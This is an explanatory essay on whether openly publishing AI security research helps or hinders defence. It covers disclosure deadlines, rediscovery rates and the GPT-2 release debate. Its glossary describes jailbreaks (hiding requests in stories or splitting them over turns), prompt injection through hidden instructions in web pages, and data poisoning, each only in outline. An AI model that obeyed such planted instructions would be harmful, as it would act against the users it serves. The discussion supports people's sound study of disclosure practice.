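# Does open publication help or hinder security research on AI systems?

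## What open publication means in AI security research

Security research on AI systems studies how people can deliberately make those systems fail. Much of it now concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to produce text by training on huge collections of it. Researchers look for ways to make a model give answers that its developer trained it to refuse, leak private data or follow a stranger's instructions, and then write up what worked. Most of these papers are free to read as soon as they are finished, and many come with the code and data behind the experiments. This is dual-use research, meaning that it can serve both protection and harm, because a description that helps a developer repair a model may also help someone else attack it.

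The literature is already large. The survey *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), by Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), covers 272 papers on attacks and defences that work through a model's prompts, in a collection last updated in May 2026.

### Four choices under one name

"Open publication" combines four decisions: who may read the paper, when it appears, what the authors release with it, and whom they tell first. Most of this division comes from Ovadya and Whittlestone's *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (2019), which is about faked voices, faces and text rather than attacks on language models. They thought arguing over "release" against "don't release" was polarising their field, and sorted the options by content, timing and distribution instead.

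Open access means anyone can read a publication without paying. A paywall limits readers to those who pay or whose institution subscribes. Authors can also give material only to people who apply and explain what they want it for, or share it only within a group whose members trust one another.

The quickest way to publish is to post a preprint, a paper made public before or without peer review. Authors who prefer to wait can set a date, reassess the risk every couple of months, or hold back until some outside event, such as another team publishing the same technique.

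The word "open" is vaguest about what is published. A paper may report only that a flaw exists, or it may explain the method in full. It may also come with artefacts, meaning anything released besides the text, such as code, attack prompts, datasets or a ready-made tool. Ovadya and Whittlestone distinguish three hazards. Knowing that an attack is possible can alert people who had not thought of it (an attention hazard). Detailed information or data helps people who already have some skill (a data hazard), and working software helps people who have almost none (a product hazard). Their example of a restrained release is Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's facial expressions in video in real time. Its researchers described the technique but withheld the code, and Ovadya and Whittlestone noted that three years later nobody had turned it into an easily used product. Hong and colleagues,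 by contrast, released their testing platform together with a database of 445,752 jailbreak prompt pairs from 48 sources. Open access covers only a paper's text, so a paper can be open access whether or not its artefacts are released.

The last decision is whether to warn the developer of the affected model before publishing. In coordinated disclosure, researchers report their findings privately and publish after a fix or a deadline. Otherwise, the developer finds out when everyone else does. Readers may not be able to tell from a preprint whether the developer had months of warning or none.

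### How the papers reach their readers

Most AI security papers first appear on arXiv, a repository founded in 1991 that charges neither authors nor readers. Volunteer moderators check that a submission is on topic and has some scholarly value, but arXiv does no peer review. Scientific American put the typical wait for publication at a day, compared with half a year or more at traditional journals.

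Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 40,363 papers in September 2026, about twice the 20,569 of two years earlier, and counts AI writing and research tools among the causes. On 1 October arXiv introduced a temporary limit on how many papers each person may submit. The Russian outlet The Insider reports that the limit is two papers a calendar month, counted only against the co-author who uploads them. A team with one flaw to report can still post it immediately, so the limit should do little to delay any single finding. The growth in submissions is probably harder on readers, because a company's security staff must now find the few papers relevant to their product among many more that no referee has screened.

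Peer review comes later, and in computing it happens mainly at conferences. The four leading security conferences are the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, USENIX Security, NDSS and the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security. They publish a substantial share of the research on AI security. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) worked with a set of 359 AI security and safety papers from these conferences for 2020 to 2024 in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*.

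Papers from USENIX, the NDSS Symposium, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, and the ACM are now all free to read. USENIX has made its proceedings free since 2008, according to *Help USENIX Support Open Access* (anne, 2012), a post on its website. NDSS promises free proceedings for 2027, and the IEEE symposium publishes papers open access once authors submit the final version. The ACM, the main professional society for computing, was the last of the four. It opened its whole Digital Library on 1 January 2026, as UKSG's *ACM now fully OA* (2026) confirms. The big machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) also put their papers online for free.

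The ACM's library is free to read, but from 2026 either the corresponding author's institution or the authors must pay to publish in it. ACM SIGDOC's *ACM transition to open access* (2025) lists a 2026 charge of $250 per conference paper for members and $350 for others, rising to the full rates of $700 and $1,000 in 2027, though authors who cannot pay may ask for a waiver. This charge gives an independent researcher who has found a flaw a reason to stay with arXiv. A smaller problem for readers is that open papers can still be awkward to find. Rand (2026), who had campaigned for the change to open access, complained that the ACM had meanwhile moved its search function and author profiles behind a new paid tier.

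Preprints make AI security research public sooner than conferences do. The first deadline for USENIX Security 2027 was 25 August 2026, and papers accepted from that round go online after 14 January 2027, between four and five months later. Papers from the second round, due in January, appear on the first day of the symposium in August. Authors in the first round can ask USENIX to hold their paper until that day, almost a year after they submitted it. Both USENIX and the IEEE symposium let authors post a preprint during review, so an attack may have been public for half a year by the time it passes peer review.

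### What a paywall stops

A paywall restricts access by money and affiliation, regardless of why someone wants the paper. An attacker who can pay or has a university login can read it, while a volunteer who maintains a small open-source chatbot may not be able to. OpenAIRE's *Opening computing research to the world*, an interview on the ACM's move to open access, notes that researchers at under-resourced institutions often have no access to comprehensive digital libraries.

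A paywall also doesn't cover much of the material an attacker would want. Publishers usually show the title and abstract to everyone, which is enough to reveal that an attack exists. Code and prompts tend to be on separate hosting sites that the publisher doesn't control. If there is also a preprint, the text is free elsewhere. A paywall may put off a casual reader with little skill, but that reader would get more from a ready-made tool than from a paper's description of the method.

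This argument is inferred from how paywalls work, and nobody seems to have counted how many attackers they have stopped. Still, because the main venues are already open, putting papers back behind paywalls would be a poor way to restrict dangerous detail. Authors have far more influence by choosing what to include in a paper, what to release with it, and when.

### The kinds of flaw

A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model produce something its developer trained or configured it to refuse. For example, a visitor might word a request so that a museum chatbot set up to discuss only the exhibits writes a limerick about football. Hong and colleagues catalogue methods such as hiding a request inside a story, splitting it into innocent-looking parts and spreading it over several turns of conversation.

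*Prompt injection* plants instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them. The victim is often the user. For example, a recipe site might contain a hidden instruction for AI assistants to end every summary with the word "pineapple", which then appears in the summary a user asked for. The attack becomes serious when the assistant can also send messages or spend money.

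In *model extraction*, an attacker copies a model by sending it inputs and collecting its outputs. Someone could send thousands of flower photographs to a paid identification service, record the names it returns, and train a rival program on the labeled photographs without seeing the original's inner workings.

*Extraction of training data* recovers text or images the model learned from. If a model has memorised an obscure poem from somebody's blog, a user who supplies the first line may get the rest word for word. The same weakness could expose medical notes or passwords.

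In *data poisoning*, an attacker adds or alters training material before or during training so that the finished model misbehaves in a chosen way. For example, a prankster might fill public web pages with the claim that an invented village has a heron as its mascot, and a model later trained on those pages would repeat it as fact.

Researchers disagree about whether such flaws need a category of their own, and Piao and colleagues set out both positions. On one view, AI flaws are special because they involve rules that a system inferred from data, whereas programmers write the rules of ordinary software explicitly. On the other, only the outcome matters, so a command that leaks sensitive data is a security flaw whether it passed through a database or a language model. The answer affects repair, because a programmer can often correct a faulty line of code, but no single line makes a model susceptible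 to manipulation through stories.

Papers usually report the strength of an attack as its *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that achieve the attack's stated goal under a given test. Hong and colleagues tie each result to the model, the attack, any defence in place, the sample of requests, and the judge, which is often another model that labels answers as harmful or harmless. Settings such as the number of permitted queries also matter. The rate is therefore not a fixed property of the attack, though it is easy to misread as one.

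Researchers tested how much test conditions affect results by running 20 attacks and nine defences on 11 models, using the same 100 harmful requests and three automated judges. A low success rate sometimes meant only that the model was unable to carry out the disguised request, which isn't evidence of better safety. Leaving out one method could reverse the ranking of whole classes of attack. Changing the judge's description of the behaviour it was looking for could change the success rate for the same answers. A claim that an attack "works 90% of the time" should therefore include the test conditions, which may be very different from those in the product that people use.

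### Hosted and open-weight models

A developer's options for dealing with a published flaw depend on where the model runs. A *hosted model* runs on its developer's servers, and users reach it over the internet. The developer can train it further, change its standing instructions or put a filter in front of it, and the change reaches every user. Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight model*, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour. The developer can publish a better version but cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded, and someone who wants the flaw can keep the old copy.

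An outsider usually has *black-box* access to a hosted model, which means sending inputs and reading outputs. Open weights give *white-box* access to the model's internal calculations, and Hong and colleagues describe the strategies this allows as fundamentally stronger. An attacker can use those calculations to search for effective inputs, or retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. Some of the inputs that researchers find this way also work on other models, including hosted ones. Defenders can also use white-box access to examine the model directly and rerun an attack on an unchanged copy. A hosted model may change before a second team can check the first team's result.

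Developers can change a hosted model, but they can't be sure of fixing a flaw without causing other problems. In tests by Hong and colleagues, defences could reduce harmful answers while making the model worse at ordinary tasks, and could even turn a safe answer into a harmful one. Piao and colleagues list whether models can be "patched" at all as an open question in the field.

### The two opposed claims

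The argument for openness is that secrecy hurts defenders more than attackers. Attackers have the motive and time to find flaws, and they can trade them with each other without relying on published research. Firms that build on somebody else's model have no such network and depend on what researchers publish. Open methods let outsiders check whether an attack is real, measure it on other systems and build defences against it. Ovadya and Whittlestone also report the argument that withholding research is futile where the incentives to develop a technique are strong or the barriers are low, because the misuse will happen anyway. Restriction also leaves knowledge of the dangers with a few research groups, who then control how the technology develops.

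The argument against open publication is that it lets people use attacks they could not have developed themselves. An attacker needs only one method that works, while defenders have to deal with all of them, across products that others maintain and copies that nobody can recall. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe an "access ratchet", in which a harmful capability becomes much harder to contain once it is easy to use and has proved worth using. On this view, a delay is worth having if defenders use the time, even when a flaw would have come out eventually. Every prompt collection or finished tool that researchers release shortens that delay.

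## How disclosure deadlines work in software security

Security researchers who study ordinary software were arguing about whether to delay publishing flaws long before chatbots existed, and many now settle the question with a deadline. They report a flaw privately to the vendor (the company or volunteer project that maintains the software), then publish it after a set number of days. The period between the private report and publication is the *embargo*. AI companies now set embargoes too, because their models have begun to find thousands of flaws in other people's software.

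### From secrecy to a fixed date

In the 1980s, people who found a security flaw usually told only the vendor or shared the details on a closed mailing list. From 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University passed such reports to vendors and published an advisory once there was a fix. Vendors had little reason to hurry, because their customers didn't know about the flaws and they could ignore a report for months without losing sales.

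Finders responded to this with *full disclosure*, publishing the details of a flaw at once, without waiting for the vendor. From 1993, they could do so on a public mailing list called Bugtraq. Administrators who read the list could switch off the vulnerable feature the same day, and the vendor had to explain itself to its customers. But attackers could read the list too, and anyone who needed the feature had no protection until the vendor released a patch (corrected code).

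In 2000, CERT/CC adopted a policy of publishing vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch ready. It could change the date for an unusually serious threat or a flaw in a technical standard. The policy was a form of coordinated disclosure, also called responsible disclosure, with a fixed deadline that gave vendors time to work on a patch but didn't let them block publication.

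Some researchers continued to let vendors choose the disclosure date. The founders of Project Zero, a Google team that has searched for flaws in widely used software since 2014, had tried this for over a decade. Project Zero (2019) reports that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team therefore gave every vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before the details became public.

Vendors usually met the deadline. In February 2015, Project Zero began allowing 14 extra days for a patch that was nearly ready. From then until July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within the extra 14. The team published the remaining 60, about 3%, without a patch. It also found that one vendor had become 40% faster over seven years. These figures come from the team that set the deadline, and there is no comparison group. Project Zero also acknowledges that some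 vendors dealt with its reports ahead of others that had no deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying fixes for flaws that other people reported.

### One report, from discovery to publication

On 30 October 2026 Project Zero reported a flaw in the frameworks of Apple's macOS. Before the team sends such a report, a researcher confirms that the flaw is real and writes a technical description, often with a proof of concept. This is a short program that triggers the flaw but would need much more work to become a usable attack. The team then sends the report to the vendor and states the deadline, which for this flaw is 28 January 2027. It lists the vendor, the product and both dates on its public *Reporting Transparency* page and keeps the technical details in a restricted tracker.

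Willis (2025) introduced these early notices because a patch may have to pass through several companies. After a chip maker fixes its driver, a phone stays vulnerable until the phone maker includes the fix in an update and the owner installs it. A notice lets the phone maker ask the chip maker about the coming fix. Project Zero doubts that the notice helps attackers much, since all complex software has flaws and the notice doesn't describe the one that was found.

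The vendor's engineers then reproduce the flaw, write a patch, check that it breaks nothing else and release it. If they decline to fix the flaw, Project Zero makes its report public and adds its own assessment of their response.

Under the "90 + 30" rule that Willis (2021) introduced, if a vendor patched a flaw within 90 days, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users could install the update. A patch on day 47 meant publication on day 77. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, ended this rule on 13 November 2026. Under the current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Project Zero publishes the details on day 90 regardless of when, or whether, the vendor patches the flaw. The team had already tried this approach in 2020, when vendors were fixing 97.7% of its reported flaws by the deadline, according to Security Magazine.

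For a vendor that patches on day 47, the new rule postpones publication by 13 days. Pressure on vendors increases later, when the period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

Flaws that attackers are already exploiting get only seven days. From 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report these flaws within 24 hours, though to the authorities and not to the public, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). Project Zero has extended its deadlines in five cases over 12 years. One was Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in computer processors, for which it waited 216 days.

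An embargo can also end early if someone leaks the details. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports two such leaks, both involving discoveries by the security firm Calif. After the first, the developers of the programming language PHP had to rush out a release in October. After the second, Calif announced on 17 November that it was going public early with a flaw in Java, and Oracle and the OpenJDK project released fixes that afternoon. Calif then published its analysis but held back the exploits (working attack programs) for particular applications. Project Zero cites the risk of leaks as one reason it refuses to share its reports with third parties during an embargo.

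### What publication does to repairs and attacks

The best-known evidence that publication speeds up repairs comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues, 2010), which combined records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq. Once an unpatched flaw became public, the estimated chance that the vendor would release a patch at any given moment rose by nearly two and a half times. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones. Flaws were not made public at random, so the estimate depends on how well the researchers adjusted for differences between them. It also measures only speed, and a hurried patch can be incomplete.

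Patches can attract attacks too. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) used decoy computers to compare attacks on secret flaws, public flaws without a patch, and public flaws with a patch. On average, the patched flaws drew the most attacks. When a vendor patched a flaw that had not been public, attacks jumped and then slowly declined, probably because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then target anyone who hasn't updated. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) attributes a large share of real-world harm to flaws like these, where a patch exists but many users haven't installed it.

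Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, studied attacks both before and after disclosure. They searched records of files that 11 million computers around the world had downloaded, looking for malicious files that exploited known flaws, and checked which files had appeared before the flaw became public. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited in secret, for 312 days on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks grew by up to 100,000 times.

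That increase in attacks is often cited as an argument against disclosure, but the 312 days before disclosure are just as relevant. Secrecy had protected the attackers for most of a year, until publication let defenders look for them. Some of the increase may also reflect better detection once security firms knew what to search for. Still, many more attackers were now using the flaws, and users without the patch were worse off. The study covers only flaws that attackers had already found, so it doesn't show how much risk a researcher adds by publishing a flaw that nobody else knows about.

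Attackers have since become much quicker. *How Low Can You Go?* (Charrier and Weiner, 2024), from the security firm Mandiant, puts the average time between a patch and the first known attack at 63 days in 2018 and 2019, 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and five days in 2023. These averages leave out the many flaws that nobody exploits. By November 2026 Silvanovich was treating the gap as zero, because attackers can use language models to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. She calls this a reasonable but imperfect model of what attackers do and gives no measured average.

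If she is right, one of Project Zero's older arguments is weaker now. The team used to say that publishing an unfixed flaw barely helped attackers in the short term, because its reports usually covered only one of several flaws that an attack required, and anyone skilled enough to exploit the rest could manage without the report. This argument assumed that building the attack took a lot of skilled work. If language models greatly reduce that work, a published report is more useful to an attacker, and shorter deadlines will probably leave more flaws unfixed on the day of publication.

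Vendors made a similar objection when Project Zero consulted them. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), they feared that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their processes. They also warned that a harsh deadline might push them to fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more severe ones, or make some vendors give up trying. Project Zero kept the change but spread it over more than a year.

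### Rediscovery

The case for shortening an embargo depends mostly on how often someone else independently finds the same flaw, which is called *rediscovery*. A long embargo does users little harm if rediscovery is rare, but if it is common, attackers may be using the flaw while its finder waits for a patch.

A simple model assumes that other people find a given flaw at a steady average rate of λ (lambda) times per day. The chance that at least one of them finds it during an embargo of t days is

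1 − e^(−λt)

where e is about 2.718. When λ is small, the chance of getting through one day without a rediscovery is roughly 1 − λ. Getting through t days requires this to happen t times in a row, with a chance of (1 − λ)^t, which is very close to e^(−λt). Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one rediscovery.

The table uses two invented rates.

| Length of embargo | One rediscovery per 1,000 days | One rediscovery per 100 days |
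|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3.0% | 26% |
| 45 days | 4.4% | 36% |
| 60 days | 5.8% | 45% |
| 90 days | 8.6% | 59% |

Cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 lowers the risk that someone else finds the flaw before publication by less than six percentage points at the slow rate and by 33 at the fast one. This helps users only if the patch also comes sooner. If the vendor needs 90 days whatever the deadline, and nobody else has found the flaw by day 30, then at the fast rate there is a 45% chance that someone will find it by day 90, and that person may be another honest researcher. Publishing on day 30 is certain to reveal the flaw to everyone. The short deadline therefore makes sense if it makes vendors work faster, or if attackers probably have the flaw already.

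Actual rates of rediscovery vary widely. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of the research organisation RAND studied a private collection of about 200 exploits for flaws that were not public, and estimated that outsiders discovered 5.7% of the flaws within a year. In the model this is about one rediscovery per 6,200 days, so a 90-day embargo would carry a 1.4% risk. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) looked for duplicate reports in public records instead. They estimated that 20% of flaws in Android, Google's phone software, were rediscovered within 90 days, which is equivalent to about one rediscovery per 400 days.

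The Android data also show an error in the model. At a constant rate, 20% after 90 days should become almost 26% after 120, but Herr and colleagues found just over 21%. Some flaws are easier to find than others, and the easy ones probably turn up early, leaving the harder ones. A single average rate therefore understates the danger for an easy flaw and overstates it for a hard one.

AI tools could make it more likely that several parties will find the same flaw, especially if many people point similar models at the same code. Silvanovich says language models have already had this effect, and her own team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says one of the company's bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws) received 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. That fits her claim, but Google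 doesn't give the total number of reports, so the increase may partly come from more people taking part.

Some maintainers are already tempted to treat any flaw found with a language model as trivially discoverable by others. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Jacob, 2026) replies to a mailing-list discussion in which Jeremy Stanley had considered doing this. Criminals also use these tools. The Next Web describes a case Google reported in May 2026, in which a criminal group used an AI model to find an unknown flaw and planned to exploit it on a large scale. Before the group could do so, Google found the flaw and warned the vendor. Cases like this show that attackers can rediscover flaws, but nobody has published a current value of λ from which to calculate the right deadline.

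### The deadlines AI companies set

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) three days after Project Zero's change. For reports it sends from 1 January 2027, the company will shorten its deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and to 45 for all others.

Anthropic argues that the old deadlines assumed people would write fixes at human speed and that two finders would rarely discover the same flaw. It considers both assumptions out of date because models can help write patches, and when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. It says it is seeing more rediscovery but doesn't publish the rate.

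Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows exceptions to the deadline. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days. Flaws in critical infrastructure, or in specifications that many programs follow, can get a separate timetable. Flaws under active attack have a seven-day deadline, which can be extended by another seven days. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, and it will publish at the deadline even if nobody replies.

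After a patch comes out, Anthropic generally waits 30 days before publishing full technical details, down from 45. Project Zero has just abolished this kind of wait, on the grounds that attackers can read the patch anyway. Anthropic keeps it to give users time to update. The wait probably does little against attackers who can analyse patches, but it may slow down people who need the details spelled out.

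Anthropic and Project Zero also disagree about whether severity should affect the deadline, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* points out. Project Zero gives every flaw the same deadline because severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it. A severe flaw does more damage whether an attacker rediscovers it or it becomes public before the fix, so severity alone is a weak reason for a shorter embargo. A better reason may be that maintainers can fix serious flaws first. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's severity rating, so a maintainer who rates a flaw lower can get 15 more days.

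It is less clear that maintainers can keep up. On 2 November 2026 the dashboard where Anthropic tracks its findings listed 5,087 reported flaws in 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports and, as far as the company knew, patched 629 of the flaws, or about one in eight. That share will rise as maintainers deal with older reports. It also understates how many reports they have reviewed, because 3,225 went out without an independent check and may include false alarms, which need no patch.

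The dashboard also shows a delay before disclosure deadlines start. Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate findings. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by this route. Some of the rest turned out to be duplicates of earlier reports, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to send many others. Others can rediscover a flaw as soon as it becomes findable, which is before the maintainer receives the report and the embargo starts. A flaw that waits two months for human review and then gets a 30-day deadline has been at risk for three months when the deadline expires.

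Outsiders can partly check Anthropic's record-keeping. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, the company publishes a hash, a string of characters that is computed from the details but doesn't reveal them. Once the details are public, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that nobody changed them.

Anthropic has not always kept to its own deadline. In June 2026 VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day limit without publication and expected another 168 to reach it within a month. In November Anthropic still had overdue reports of serious flaws, and it gave the maintainers of the affected software 30 more days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* points out that these flaws had already passed a deadline three times as long as the new one.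 If Anthropic makes exceptions as freely under the new policy, the 30-day deadline will put less pressure on maintainers than it appears to.

Critics think the pressure is already too great. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who predicted that maintainers would "burn out and give up" under Project Zero's new policy. It also cites a VulnCheck count of 100,000 new flaws in 2026, more than double the total for 2025. Users have to keep pace too. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys says that organisations that install patches monthly are now slower than disclosure.

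Anthropic accepts that shorter deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers. It includes a proposed patch or workaround with its reports where it can, and tries to agree on a pace before sending a project a large batch of reports. It also offers some maintainers free scans and six months' free use of Claude. Findings from the free scans are exempt from the new deadlines if no human has reviewed them. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation launched Akrites, a shared response team for critical open-source projects, with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its founding members. Akrites could help projects that have no security staff, although someone who knows the code still has to check each patch.

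OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (22 September 2025) sets no fixed deadline. It keeps reports private by default, and the company usually publishes only with the vendor's explicit consent. Before OpenAI reports a flaw found by an automated system, a security engineer checks it. Like Anthropic's policy, it covers flaws in other people's software, while reports about the companies' own models go through separate channels.

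OpenAI can still publish without consent if there is credible evidence of attacks, if the vendor can't be reached or hasn't acted with enough diligence, or if publication is necessary to protect the public. It may also inform government agencies and other coordinating bodies instead of the public. This flexibility helps a volunteer who needs four months for a difficult repair, but it brings back some of the uncertainty that led Project Zero to adopt deadlines. If a maintainer answers every email but never ships a patch, Anthropic would normally publish the flaw after 30 or 45 days, plus any extension, while OpenAI could keep it secret until it decides that the maintainer has had long enough.

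## When a published finding favours attackers or defenders

Disclosure deadlines suit software because vendors can usually fix it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether the same reasoning applies to AI research. They tentatively concluded that publication gives less protection in AI than in software, and that in a significant share of cases it does more to enable misuse than to prevent it.

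Their analysis covers only security and leaves out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and outside scrutiny of laboratories. A finding that favours attackers by their analysis could therefore still be worth publishing.

### The dispute over GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs after training on 40 gigabytes of internet text. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, product reviews and comments, so it released a much smaller model and withheld the full one. OpenAI described this as "an experiment in responsible disclosure" in *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

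The phrase "responsible disclosure" came from software security, where it refers to flaws that a vendor can remove. OpenAI used the phrase for withholding GPT-2, a working tool, and no vendor could issue a patch to protect readers from anyone who might use the model to deceive them.

OpenAI later released larger versions in stages, studying the risks between releases, and shared the model privately with research partners. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI thought the two practices together would probably become a foundation of responsible publication in AI. Eric Zelikman defended the original decision in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that researchers had to consider how people would misuse what they released.

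A team at the University of Washington disagreed. It built a model called Grover to write fake news, so that defenders could see what an attacker might do. The team published the dataset and the code for building the model. It first shared the larger versions' weights (their parameters) with researchers who asked by email, then released them to everyone several months later. The team argued that malicious people could easily build their own model, that understanding an attack helps defenders prepare, and that secrecy is a poor form of security.

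Even the team that released Grover saw a place for some control. In *Why We Released Grover*, Zellers (2019) suggested that reviewers might study a smaller model's code and vote on whether its makers should release the full model. He admitted the idea still had problems.

Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay, saying these models weren't dangerous. When his own team released one, he accepted that they were, but said the danger made openness more necessary because researchers needed the tools to guard against misuse. He compared this with information security research. His later argument works only if researchers can use access to a model to develop defences.

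Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, replicated GPT-2 while OpenAI was withholding it, and published their version. They wanted to show that withholding the model was futile because a malicious person could do the same. Gokaslan pointed out that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month, while OpenAI was taking several. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

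The students proved that two people with training in the field could rebuild GPT-2. This is little evidence of what an ordinary spammer could do, since a spammer could not have rebuilt the model but could download the copy the students published.

OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November 2019. Other groups had released bigger models since August, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release. The example is a weak test of whether delay reduces misuse, since anyone who wanted a large model could already get one elsewhere.

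### How much attackers gain

Shevlane and Dafoe thought that people debating publication had borrowed conclusions from software security without checking whether those conclusions applied to AI. To check, Shevlane and Dafoe listed the factors that determine how useful a finding is to attackers and to defenders.

How much publication helps attackers depends mostly on whether they would have had the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call *counterfactual possession*. Publication adds little if attackers are likely to discover a method themselves and to share discoveries with one another, so that one skilled person supplies many others.

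Publishing a finding can help attackers even if the most capable of them could have made it themselves. A state disinformation agency might employ people who could do the research, but many smaller groups could not. Whether a finding favours attackers or defenders also depends on what the researchers release. Many people may be able to rebuild a model from a paper's description even though very few could have had the original idea.

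Shevlane and Dafoe reject two related justifications for publishing, that another research group would soon publish the same thing and that the paper adds only a little to existing literature. They think authors should make the decision they would want the whole field to adopt. Suppose five teams hold the same dangerous finding and each publishes because the other four probably will. Each team's prediction is correct, but the finding is public only because all five reasoned this way.

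This principle works well for a conference or laboratory that can set rules for many authors, but less well for a single author who cannot bind anyone else. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a "defector problem", in which some groups gain a competitive edge by ignoring an agreement to hold back. If a rival is certain to publish the same finding within days, holding back protects nobody. But authors are rarely that certain, and they have a career interest in believing that someone is about to publish before them.

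A published finding helps attackers only if they come across it, understand it and can apply it. Whether they find and understand it depends partly on how the paper presents it. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money, equipment or further expertise.

Defensive research can help attackers too. When the Grover team ran its fake articles through a detector and kept only those that passed, the remaining articles were harder to detect unless the team retrained the detector on many of them. A forger with free access to the detector could filter articles the same way.

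Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publishing a finding most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. These attackers are skilled enough to use the finding but not to discover it themselves.

The size of the zone varies. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, even very capable attackers gain from reading about it. A ready-made program extends the zone down to "script kiddies", people who run other people's attack tools but can't write their own. A scientific insight is most valuable to experts who had nearly found it themselves, and trained weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

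Withholding code may keep less skilled attackers out only for a while, because other researchers often make a method easier to use. Critics of OpenAI said GPT-2 would be of little use for propaganda because its text was hard to steer. Two other models, Grover and Socher's CTRL, soon let users guide the text with details such as a headline. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore advise authors to consider what their line of research is likely to lead to, as well as what their current paper makes possible.

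### How much defenders gain

Defenders may also know about a problem already. A warning is valuable when a system has many hidden flaws and nobody knows which ones matter, but redundant when there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology. A published idea for a defence is less useful if defenders would have thought of it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of Facebook, which employs many AI researchers and would probably discover a relevant insight without outside help. Smaller companies have more to learn from a public paper.

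Whether a finding favours attackers or defenders also depends on how many more people or organisations will work on a solution after publication. Their work is useful only if an effective solution exists. A small change may remove the weakness, or the weakness may be so fundamental that removing it means replacing the whole system. Sometimes defenders can't prevent an attack but can detect it, which may be enough to stop or deter the attacker.

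Finally, the solution has to reach the people at risk. The owner of a website can change its code for every visitor at once, but physical locks have to be changed building by building. In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He acknowledged that the only complete remedy was to give up master-key systems, which are useful. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he had followed the customs of computer security, where publishing a flaw usually leads to a patch.

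These defensive conditions depend on one another, so one serious weakness can cancel several strengths. Many volunteers can't protect anyone if no remedy exists, and even a perfect remedy helps little if nobody installs it. Shevlane and Dafoe don't offer a formula for combining the factors.

### Secrecy outside AI

Computer security experts say there is "no security through obscurity", while the wartime warning was that "loose lips sink ships". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2004) tried to reconcile the two. He argued that the right policy depends on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, and distinguished four situations.

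| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

The two slogans fit the open source and military cases. Many AI attacks fall under information sharing, because attackers and defenders can both make good use of the details. Intelligence agencies face the same problem when they decide what to tell one another, and the natural compromise is to share the details only with selected defenders.

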